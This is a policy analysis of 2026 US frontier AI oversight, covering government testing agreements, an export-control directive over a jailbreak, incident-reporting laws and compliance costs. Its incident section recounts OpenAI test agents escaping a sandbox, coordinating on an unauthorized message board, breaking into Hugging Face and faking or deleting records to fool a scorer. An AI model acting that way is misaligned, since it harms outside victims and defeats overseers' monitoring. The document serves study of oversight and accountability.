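Because there are few frontier developers, officials could know each one well, which CISA cannot do with 316,000 organizations. But officials could not rely on the large number of cases that makes drug reporting work. If an AI disaster happened only once or twice, a system that missed most cases might receive no reports of it. With so few developers, removing names from reports would also protect them less than it protects pilots.

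In these respects, AI is more like the manufacture of large airliners, where Boeing and Airbus dominate and disasters are rare but severe. Investigators there can learn a great deal from one crash, without hundreds of similar reports. But they need evidence, and the law requires airliners to carry flight recorders. An AI investigation board would need a similar rule, such as the duty to preserve records in the House bill on emergency shutdowns.

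## How government review before release has worked in the United States

The FDA and the FAA can keep a product off the market because Congress gave them that power. Congress has given no such power to the officials who review AI models, so they have relied on voluntary agreements, private requests and, in June 2026, export controls. The events of that summer are the closest the United States has come to trying mandatory testing of AI models, but the government has kept most of the records secret.

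### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to government testing in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. Willing companies thus gave officials much of the access that S. 2938 would make compulsory. But the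 announcement described no power to delay a release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website by May 11. People quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on the same subject.

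### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with three main steps:

- The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability.
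- The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait longer. A developer that gave officials a model on September 1 could supply its partners on October 1 and everyone else some weeks later. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

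Because the threshold depends on hacking ability, the order could miss a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons. The order cites no specific statute as the basis for the reviews and sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge a review that ran past 30 days.

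The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and did not mention CAISI. About a week later, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, the Hindustan Times article reports. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI and other companies lobbied to preserve its role, and some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

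### The June 12 directive to Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its foreign employees in the United States. The company disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit seeking government records.

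The government did not publish the directive or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets Commerce privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used these letters to restrict chip exports to China, but a ban covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. If they did use this power, its focus on weapons of mass destruction only loosely matched their reported concern, which was hacking.

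That concern was a jailbreak. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials described the evidence only verbally. As the company understood it, someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which were already known and could be found by other public models without a bypass. The government had learned of the method from a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

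This is mostly the company's account, and officials may have had stronger evidence that they did not share. But if that account is accurate, the directive shows that the government can stop a model on little evidence when no law sets a standard.

The government also had a chance to examine Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic said that in the weeks before the launch it had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Officials acted after the launch because of an outsider's report. Even with a thorough test before release, they would still have needed a way to receive such reports and judge how serious they were.

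Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a June 30 letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export the models. The company began restoring Fable 5 the next day. It had earlier restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of government-approved partners. The government has not published the partners' names or the criteria it used to select them.

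Anthropic's main recourse was to negotiate. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, which would have left the company mainly with constitutional claims or an argument that Commerce had exceeded its powers. (The FRONTIER Act's limit on other federal powers would have stopped the directive only if officials had cited imminent catastrophic risk.)

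### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The White House had asked the company to limit the model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. OpenAI agreed but objected to this kind of access process becoming "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports.

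Officials cited no statute and published no evidence of a particular danger. On July 8, they gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI could in theory have refused the request and released the model anyway, but doing so two weeks after the directive to Anthropic would have been a considerable risk.

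| Action | Legal power | Evidence given | Time taken | Company's recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary agreement | CAISI's own tests | No published limit | Presumably withdrawal |
| Executive Order 14409 | General presidential authority | Classified test results, shared "as appropriate" | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No enforceable rights, but participation is voluntary |
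| June 12 directive | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | Verbal description of one jailbreak, by Anthropic's account | 90 minutes to comply; 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls | Negotiation, with limited access to the courts |
| GPT-5.6 request | None named | None published | 12 days from limited release to approval | Refusal, at the risk of a directive |

### The unpublished framework

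The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but refused to publish it. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a White House official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials explained the framework to selected companies on August 4, while companies without an invitation still did not know what it said.

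Most of what is public comes from people briefed at those meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither term. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Several officials would share the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the final version. Testing a near-final version reduces the risk that the released model differs from the tested one, but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

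Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

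- The framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A draft executive order from May 24, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority.
- Twenty-eight messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, naming partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. This is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August, unless someone classified the document later. The choice of the May draft is also revealing because the index lists no legal analysis written after the order took effect, although by then the government had used export controls against one developer and limited another's release.

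### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that the arrangement amounts to licensing. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article of October 13, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has seen the framework and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. In a longer article for the center, Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. The export controls served as an implicit threat to any company that considered refusing.

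Both the administration's opponents and a think tank on the right have made this complaint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) used almost the same words on June 26.

The order itself appears to contradict them, because Section 3 says that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. An article in Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt.

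But the disclaimer limits only what officials can read into section 3. It does not stop them from using powers they have under other laws. The June 12 directive therefore did not breach it, even though the directive effectively required a license, in the literal sense, for two commercial models. The argument about the courts also depends on a company being willing to sue. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and OpenAI agreed to a request, so no judge had a chance to rule on the review process in either case.

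Conner is right about June and July, when two leading developers could not offer their best models to the public until officials agreed. The case is weaker for the months since. The 28 messages show that officials kept approving early partners until at least mid-September, but approving a list of early users is different from approving a general release. Open models and many smaller companies fall outside the process. It can fairly be described as informal licensing of a few companies' most capable closed models, with the companies complying because they fear another directive.

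### The September accord

President Trump took a much lighter approach on September 29, when he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

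None of the accord's four steps involves a government test or a report to an authority. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

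The accord did not replace the review framework, so developers now have both a public set of promises with no enforcement and a secret review process that the government has shown it can enforce.

### What a statute would change

Many critics of the secret process accept government testing and even a government power to stop releases. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair statutory process. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that executive measures could help quickly but that a lasting solution must also bind the next administration.

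A statute would include deadlines, published criteria and appeals only if Congress wrote them in. S. 2938 has none of these and could write an open-ended review into law. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution required a film licensing board to decide promptly and allow quick review by a judge. Similar rules might apply to AI models if courts treated them as protected speech, but whether courts would do so is an open question.

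Formal appeals can also be slower than negotiation. If the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure had governed the June 12 directive and Anthropic had asked for a hearing that evening, the secretary could still have taken until July 12 to decide, eleven days after Fable 5 returned. The procedure would have helped mainly at the start, when Commerce would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that turned up a few known, minor flaws would probably not have qualified.

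Publishing criteria is harder when the danger is hacking, since a detailed test could help attackers or let developers train a model to pass. Protect Democracy's lawsuit suggests a workable division between what is published and what stays secret. It seeks the procedure, the participants and the rules for choosing partners, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* would treat any threshold, public or secret, as a first screen. Officials would also consider changes made after training, the developer's release plans and incident reports.

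### Whether officials could handle the work

CAISI's 40 evaluations average about two a month since the first agreements. That pace might keep up with releases from a handful of companies, but the total doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was. A mandate would also add work that a voluntary tester can avoid, such as meeting legal deadlines, deciding which models qualify and defending decisions in court.

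Funding for government review has been modest. In 2024, Congress provided up to $10 million to set up the institute that became CAISI, enough for about five trials like the one Hong and colleagues ran with novices in a laboratory. The 2026 order directed the government to expand a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists but relied on existing funds. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear which agencies should do the technical work and what resources they would have for it. CISA, one of the three lead agencies, was already short of staff.

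Stable leadership may be as important as money. In April, the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher who had been leading CAISI for only a few days. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with the company. A statute could give one agency a clear role, its own budget, and a director protected from sudden removal, although the courts have allowed presidents increasing freedom to dismiss officials.

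The administration has also limited foreign help with testing. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Greek by enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Officials wanted time to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give UK AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, though the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. UK AISI is one of the best-resourced government testers in the world, and the delay leaves it less time to find problems that the American tests miss.

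## How AI incident reporting has worked so far

The government reviews of June and July 2026 concerned models that companies wanted to release. That summer's best-known AI incident came mainly from a model that OpenAI never planned to release, during one of the company's own tests. The victim, which had noticed the attack, was the first to tell the public about it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

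In July, hundreds of OpenAI's *agents* (copies of a model that work through a task with software tools) escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model drove most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

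| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents got onto the internet despite OpenAI's controls | An OpenAI team that saw some of the activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged agents probing OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | OpenAI's responders, who told the software's maker about the flaw the next day |
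| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| July 8 | Agents in the new tests reached the internet | Apparently nobody |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected an intruder it could not identify |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the breach | The public, but not who was responsible |
| July 19 | An alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI |
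| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the breach had exposed OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing which model was behind it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED does not name the agencies or give a date.

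Outsiders learned more because OpenAI gave some of them access. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at the company and read the agents' raw reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

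But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and excluded its own response to the incident. It could also redact any nonpublic information, although the investigators said they had noted in the text every removal that was important to their conclusions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question. OpenAI partly answered this in its own report, which describes the earlier alerts, and conceded that some of them could have led to a faster response. A board with subpoena power, like the one Senator Markey has proposed, could have pursued the question without the company's permission.

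OpenAI's first account also needed correcting. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the stronger model "pre-release" and said the agents had been trying to get the test's solutions. A week later, it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues then found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them. The July 21 statement also did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July, the facts most relevant to whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Wei and Heim's advice to follow a quick first notice with fuller updates would suit a case like this.

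### Which rules would have required a report

SB 53 was the only one of the three state reporting laws in force at the time. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or suffered a physical injury, so three of the law's four triggers did not apply. The remaining trigger covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

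The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, although KQED reported that it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which was designed to measure hacking. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says the attack arguably fell outside the exclusion for this reason. It describes the requirement of increased catastrophic risk as the hardest to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and was a long way from causing mass casualties.

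Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In August, Wijk and colleagues found that they had. The agents researched how to fake, edit or delete records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts examined contained successful fakery, all of it small in scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read the records, so a lawyer could still dispute whether they had deceived OpenAI. But the argument for a report was stronger by the end of August than when Snow testified.

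The table below counts deadlines from July 20, when OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role. It treats the laws and bills that were not in force as if they had been.

| Text | Status in July 2026 | Would it require a report? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Probably not | August 4 if it did | Cal OES |
| EU AI Act and Code | In force, but the Commission could not yet enforce it | Possibly, because of GPT-5.6 Sol | July 25 | EU AI Office |
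| RAISE Act | Enacted, in force from 2027 | Probably not | July 23 if it did | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Probably | July 23 | California's attorney general |
| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced June 25 | Probably, if Commerce had covered the models | July 27 at the latest | Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23 | Probably, as a loss of control | July 23 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
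| S. 2938 | In committee | No | None | None |
| Warner's Secure AI Development Act | Published July 21 | No, because reporting is voluntary | None | None |

Illinois's SB 315, also due to take effect in 2027, uses the same definition as California and New York. The internal prototype was not on the market in Europe, so OpenAI's duty to report there would probably depend on whether GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale there and how serious its part in the attack was.

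The exemption for certain tests in Moran's bill probably wouldn't cover a hacking test. It is less certain whether Commerce's list of covered models would have included an unreleased prototype. The FRONTIER Act does not define loss of control, though it is hard to think of a clearer example than hundreds of agents attacking another company without being told to. State Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident too.

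It may matter more whether the July 5 discovery was itself reportable. By then, OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of one of its internal services. If that counted as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by July 8, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Under Moran's bill, the report could have arrived as late as July 12, during the break-in.

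A report on July 8 might not have prevented anything. OpenAI had the same evidence and resumed testing, and its incident-response leaders did not yet understand why the agents' message board mattered. Within three days, officials would have had to see a danger that the company had missed and persuade or order it to stop. The FRONTIER Act would have required them only to review the report.

An SB 53 report would not have told officials much either. The law requires little more than a date and a short summary, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so officials might not have learned whether there had been earlier warnings. They recommend giving officials the power to investigate and to require more detail. They also suggest relaxing deadlines for incidents like this one so that companies can concentrate on repairs. This fits less well with the timeline OpenAI later published, because the July 5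 warning would have helped outsiders only if it had reached them within days.

### A harm that came from a test

Neither kind of duty fits this incident well. A pre-deployment mandate would not have applied to the main attacker, a prototype that was never going on sale. Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion from a model to which OpenAI had never given outsiders access. Under S. 2938 and Warner's frontier testing bill, OpenAI could have run the same test without first letting officials examine the prototype. (S. 2938 would have let the Energy Department ask for information about it.)

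The word "release" has also confused officials. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July.

Government officials reviewed GPT-5.6 and approved its broad launch on July 8, the same day that agents in OpenAI's tests got onto the internet. But a review of what customers could do with the finished product would not necessarily show what the model might do in a laboratory with its safeguards off. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so the released version was probably much safer than the one in the test.

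A mandate could increase this danger, since it would lead to more tests of hacking ability with the safeguards removed. Such tests are still needed, because without them nobody would know how capable the models are. A testing law therefore needs rules on how to contain a model during an evaluation, whether a company or the government runs the evaluation.

A reporting duty can cover internal tests, but existing state laws mostly require reports only after an injury. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or show that safeguards have failed. The break-in and the July 5 discovery would both meet all three descriptions. Companies could recognize such events without first deciding whether a model had "deceived" anyone. But "unexpected" is also a matter of judgment, and a company that expected its models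 to misbehave might report less.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

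The suit uses general laws that long predate frontier AI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. Bonta alleges under the state's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents into other organizations' systems without permission. He also alleges that the testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

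OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, together they would owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. The other remedies probably matter more. California also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

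The suit has made some information public. The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also says that OpenAI models obtained nonpublic data from Australian government websites in June. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. SB 53 does not expressly give Cal OES the power to issue such subpoenas.

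The lawsuit is the kind of accountability after harm that supporters of liability want, and it does not depend on whether the incident met SB 53's threshold. But it is slow, since the state sued four months after the attack and a judgment could take years. It may also make companies less candid, because a figure that OpenAI gave the state now appears in the complaint against the company. Companies would have fewer such incidents to disclose if they looked for them less carefully.

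That concern is valid, but it applies less in this case because OpenAI had little prospect of keeping its role secret. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and found evidence pointing to OpenAI. The suit is more likely to affect whether developers voluntarily report incidents that no victim has noticed. The legal protection in Moran's bill would make such reports less risky.

### What official channels have received

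Developers can file SB 53 reports confidentially through Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Cal OES does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, and its first yearly summary is not due until 2027.

The EU AI Office does not appear to have published a total either. The Commission has been able to enforce the reporting duty only since August 2, 2026, and does not appear to have announced any penalties under it yet.

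Without a total, nobody outside these offices can tell whether the reporting duties work. If Cal OES received no reports in 2026, that could mean that no reportable incident occurred, that developers interpreted the definition too narrowly, or that a company broke the law. If it received ten, the public still could not tell whether they described serious dangers, arrived on time, or led officials to act. A count published every few months would show only how many reports arrived, but it would take little work and need not identify a developer.

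California legislators have had the same difficulty. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her committee reviewed the law's results on October 27 (California State Assembly, *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*). The next day, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that lawmakers had questioned AI executives and experts at a committee hearing.

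Enforcement is also hard for outsiders to observe. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 in connection with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI disputes the allegation. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Prosecutors normally respond this way, but it leaves other developers without guidance on how the state interprets the law.

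### What public databases can show

Researchers and journalists rely partly on public databases instead. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, accepts submissions from anyone and usually links each incident to news stories. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Anyone can search these databases, which include harms that the frontier laws do not cover, such as fraud and discrimination.

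The main weakness of incident databases built from news stories is that they depend on someone telling the public. Such a database could have listed the Hugging Face breach on July 16, but could not have linked it to OpenAI until July 21 or described the earlier warnings until OpenAI disclosed them in August. It would have taken even longer to record OpenAI's role in a May incident. According to Mission Local, Reuters only later linked the company to agents that had hijacked a German website that month.

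News coverage also distorts the totals. Reporters are more likely to cover a famous company or a dramatic escape than a quiet failure, so a rise in entries could reflect greater public interest. An official channel could avoid this by requiring every developer to report the same kinds of events, but California's definition excludes most of what the databases collect.

METR's more specialized collection documents 44 cases of agents from leading AI companies defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI alone told California about more than 80 losses of control. The two counts use different definitions, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of underreporting, but they suggest that a public collection can miss a lot of what developers know.

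Developers may not know about every incident either. At the August hearing, Kyla Guru of Anthropic said the company had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after learning of the Hugging Face attack, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Anthropic found three cases in which a model had got into a real organization's systems because a test environment had been mistakenly connected to the internet. It then notified the organizations.

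No reporting deadline would have applied to those cases until Anthropic looked for them. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be allowed to run the models involved and analyze their training data. A legal duty to search test logs regularly would uncover more incidents than a shorter deadline for reporting known ones.

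## What each duty costs and who supports it

Searching logs, writing reports and examining models all take money and staff. Nobody appears to have published a full estimate of what either duty would cost frontier developers, so legislators have to estimate it from other industries, budget proposals and company accounts. They need to know what developers would spend to comply, what the government would spend to run the system, and what everyone would lose if useful models arrived late, though only testing is likely to delay them much.

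### The price of a report

The most detailed official figures are for the cybersecurity rule that still has not taken effect. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimates that the proposed rule would cost $2.6 billion through 2033, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the government $1.2 billion. It calculates the industry figure mostly by multiplying the hours each task should take by typical wages. It also assumes that 5 percent of covered organizations would have a reportable incident each year.

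Filing the reports would account for $79 million of the total. A standard report would take three hours at $86.29 an hour, or about $259, and an update would take 7.5 hours. Industry would spend about $1.06 billion on reading the rule and staying familiar with it, including $432 million for nearly 13 million organizations to learn that the rule does not apply to them. Keeping records would cost another $306 million.

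An AI law would avoid most of the reading cost because it would cover only a handful of companies. The government's costs would shrink less. CISA's $1.2 billion comes to about $5,700 for each of the 210,525 reports it expected, but an office that received ten AI reports a year would still need secure computers and people who could understand what had gone wrong.

CISA's three hours cover gathering the information and completing the form, but fully investigating an escape like the one at OpenAI could take engineers weeks. A careful company would investigate anyway, so the reporting duty adds only part of that cost. If a developer files ten reports a year and spends 500 extra hours on each, at $200 an hour, the total is $1 million a year. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $1 million every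 eight minutes.

### The price of a test and of waiting

Official estimates of the cost of testing are even harder to find. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These figures concern uses such as hiring. They do not cover the evaluation and reporting duties in Article 55, because legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later.

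In the United States, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million for CAISI in each of three fiscal years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. That annual amount is ten times what Congress provided in 2024 to set up CAISI's predecessor, though Congress would still have had to appropriate it. The figure is only a rough guide to what mandatory government testing would cost, because the draft did not make testing compulsory and the money would also have paid for voluntary standards and a channel for incident reports.

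A single test can be cheap by comparison. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, and a computer-based test can cost much less. Audits have no reliable price yet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that no private market for independent checks exists yet and that the government should do the checks first.

Waiting could cost a developer more than the tests themselves. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $183 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 10 percent, the 21 days of access in Senator Warner's bill would postpone about $380 million in sales. The cost would be close to zero if officials tested the model while the company was still preparing its launch.

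The June export controls are a real example, but there is no public figure for Anthropic's loss. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus named the controls as an example of government action that could harm its business. Mowshowitz gives revenue growth of 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, which implies revenue of about $127 million a day in the second quarter. At that rate, the whole company would bring in about $2.4 billion in 19 days, which is how long the shutdown lasted according to Tech Policy Press. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models.

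A developer's loss also differs from society's. If customers buy a rival's model instead, the rival gains much of what the first company loses. But if every developer's best model arrives three weeks late, customers go three weeks without better software, and revenue figures may understate what that software is worth to them. Estimates of that loss would need to consider what people could do with the new model but not with the old one.

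### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

The largest figure in the debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, with $39 billion from cheaper federal contracts and $561 billion from extra tax revenue. It does not estimate the cost of either testing before release or incident reporting.

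To estimate the savings on contracts, CCIA starts with its own finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive. It assumes that preemption would increase adoption by 20 percent, multiplies the two numbers to get a 3 percent saving, and applies that to $1.3 trillion of spending on professional services over ten years.

CCIA's tax estimate depends on a much stronger assumption. Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would increase economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. CCIA credits the whole gain to preemption, which assumes the country would get none of it while state laws remained. If preemption instead added 20 percent to that gain, in line with CCIA's assumption about contractors, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion.

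The result also depends on the choice of forecast. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. The later version lowered the estimated savings on contracts from $65 billion to $39 billion, but a different growth projection raised the estimated tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion.

CCIA's count of 131 new state AI laws comes from a list updated in July 2025, before California enacted SB 53 or New York enacted the RAISE Act. The calculation does not separate the effects of frontier safety laws from those of other AI laws. It would also credit a federal act that overrode state laws with the same $600 billion whether the act imposed a strict testing mandate or no requirements at all.

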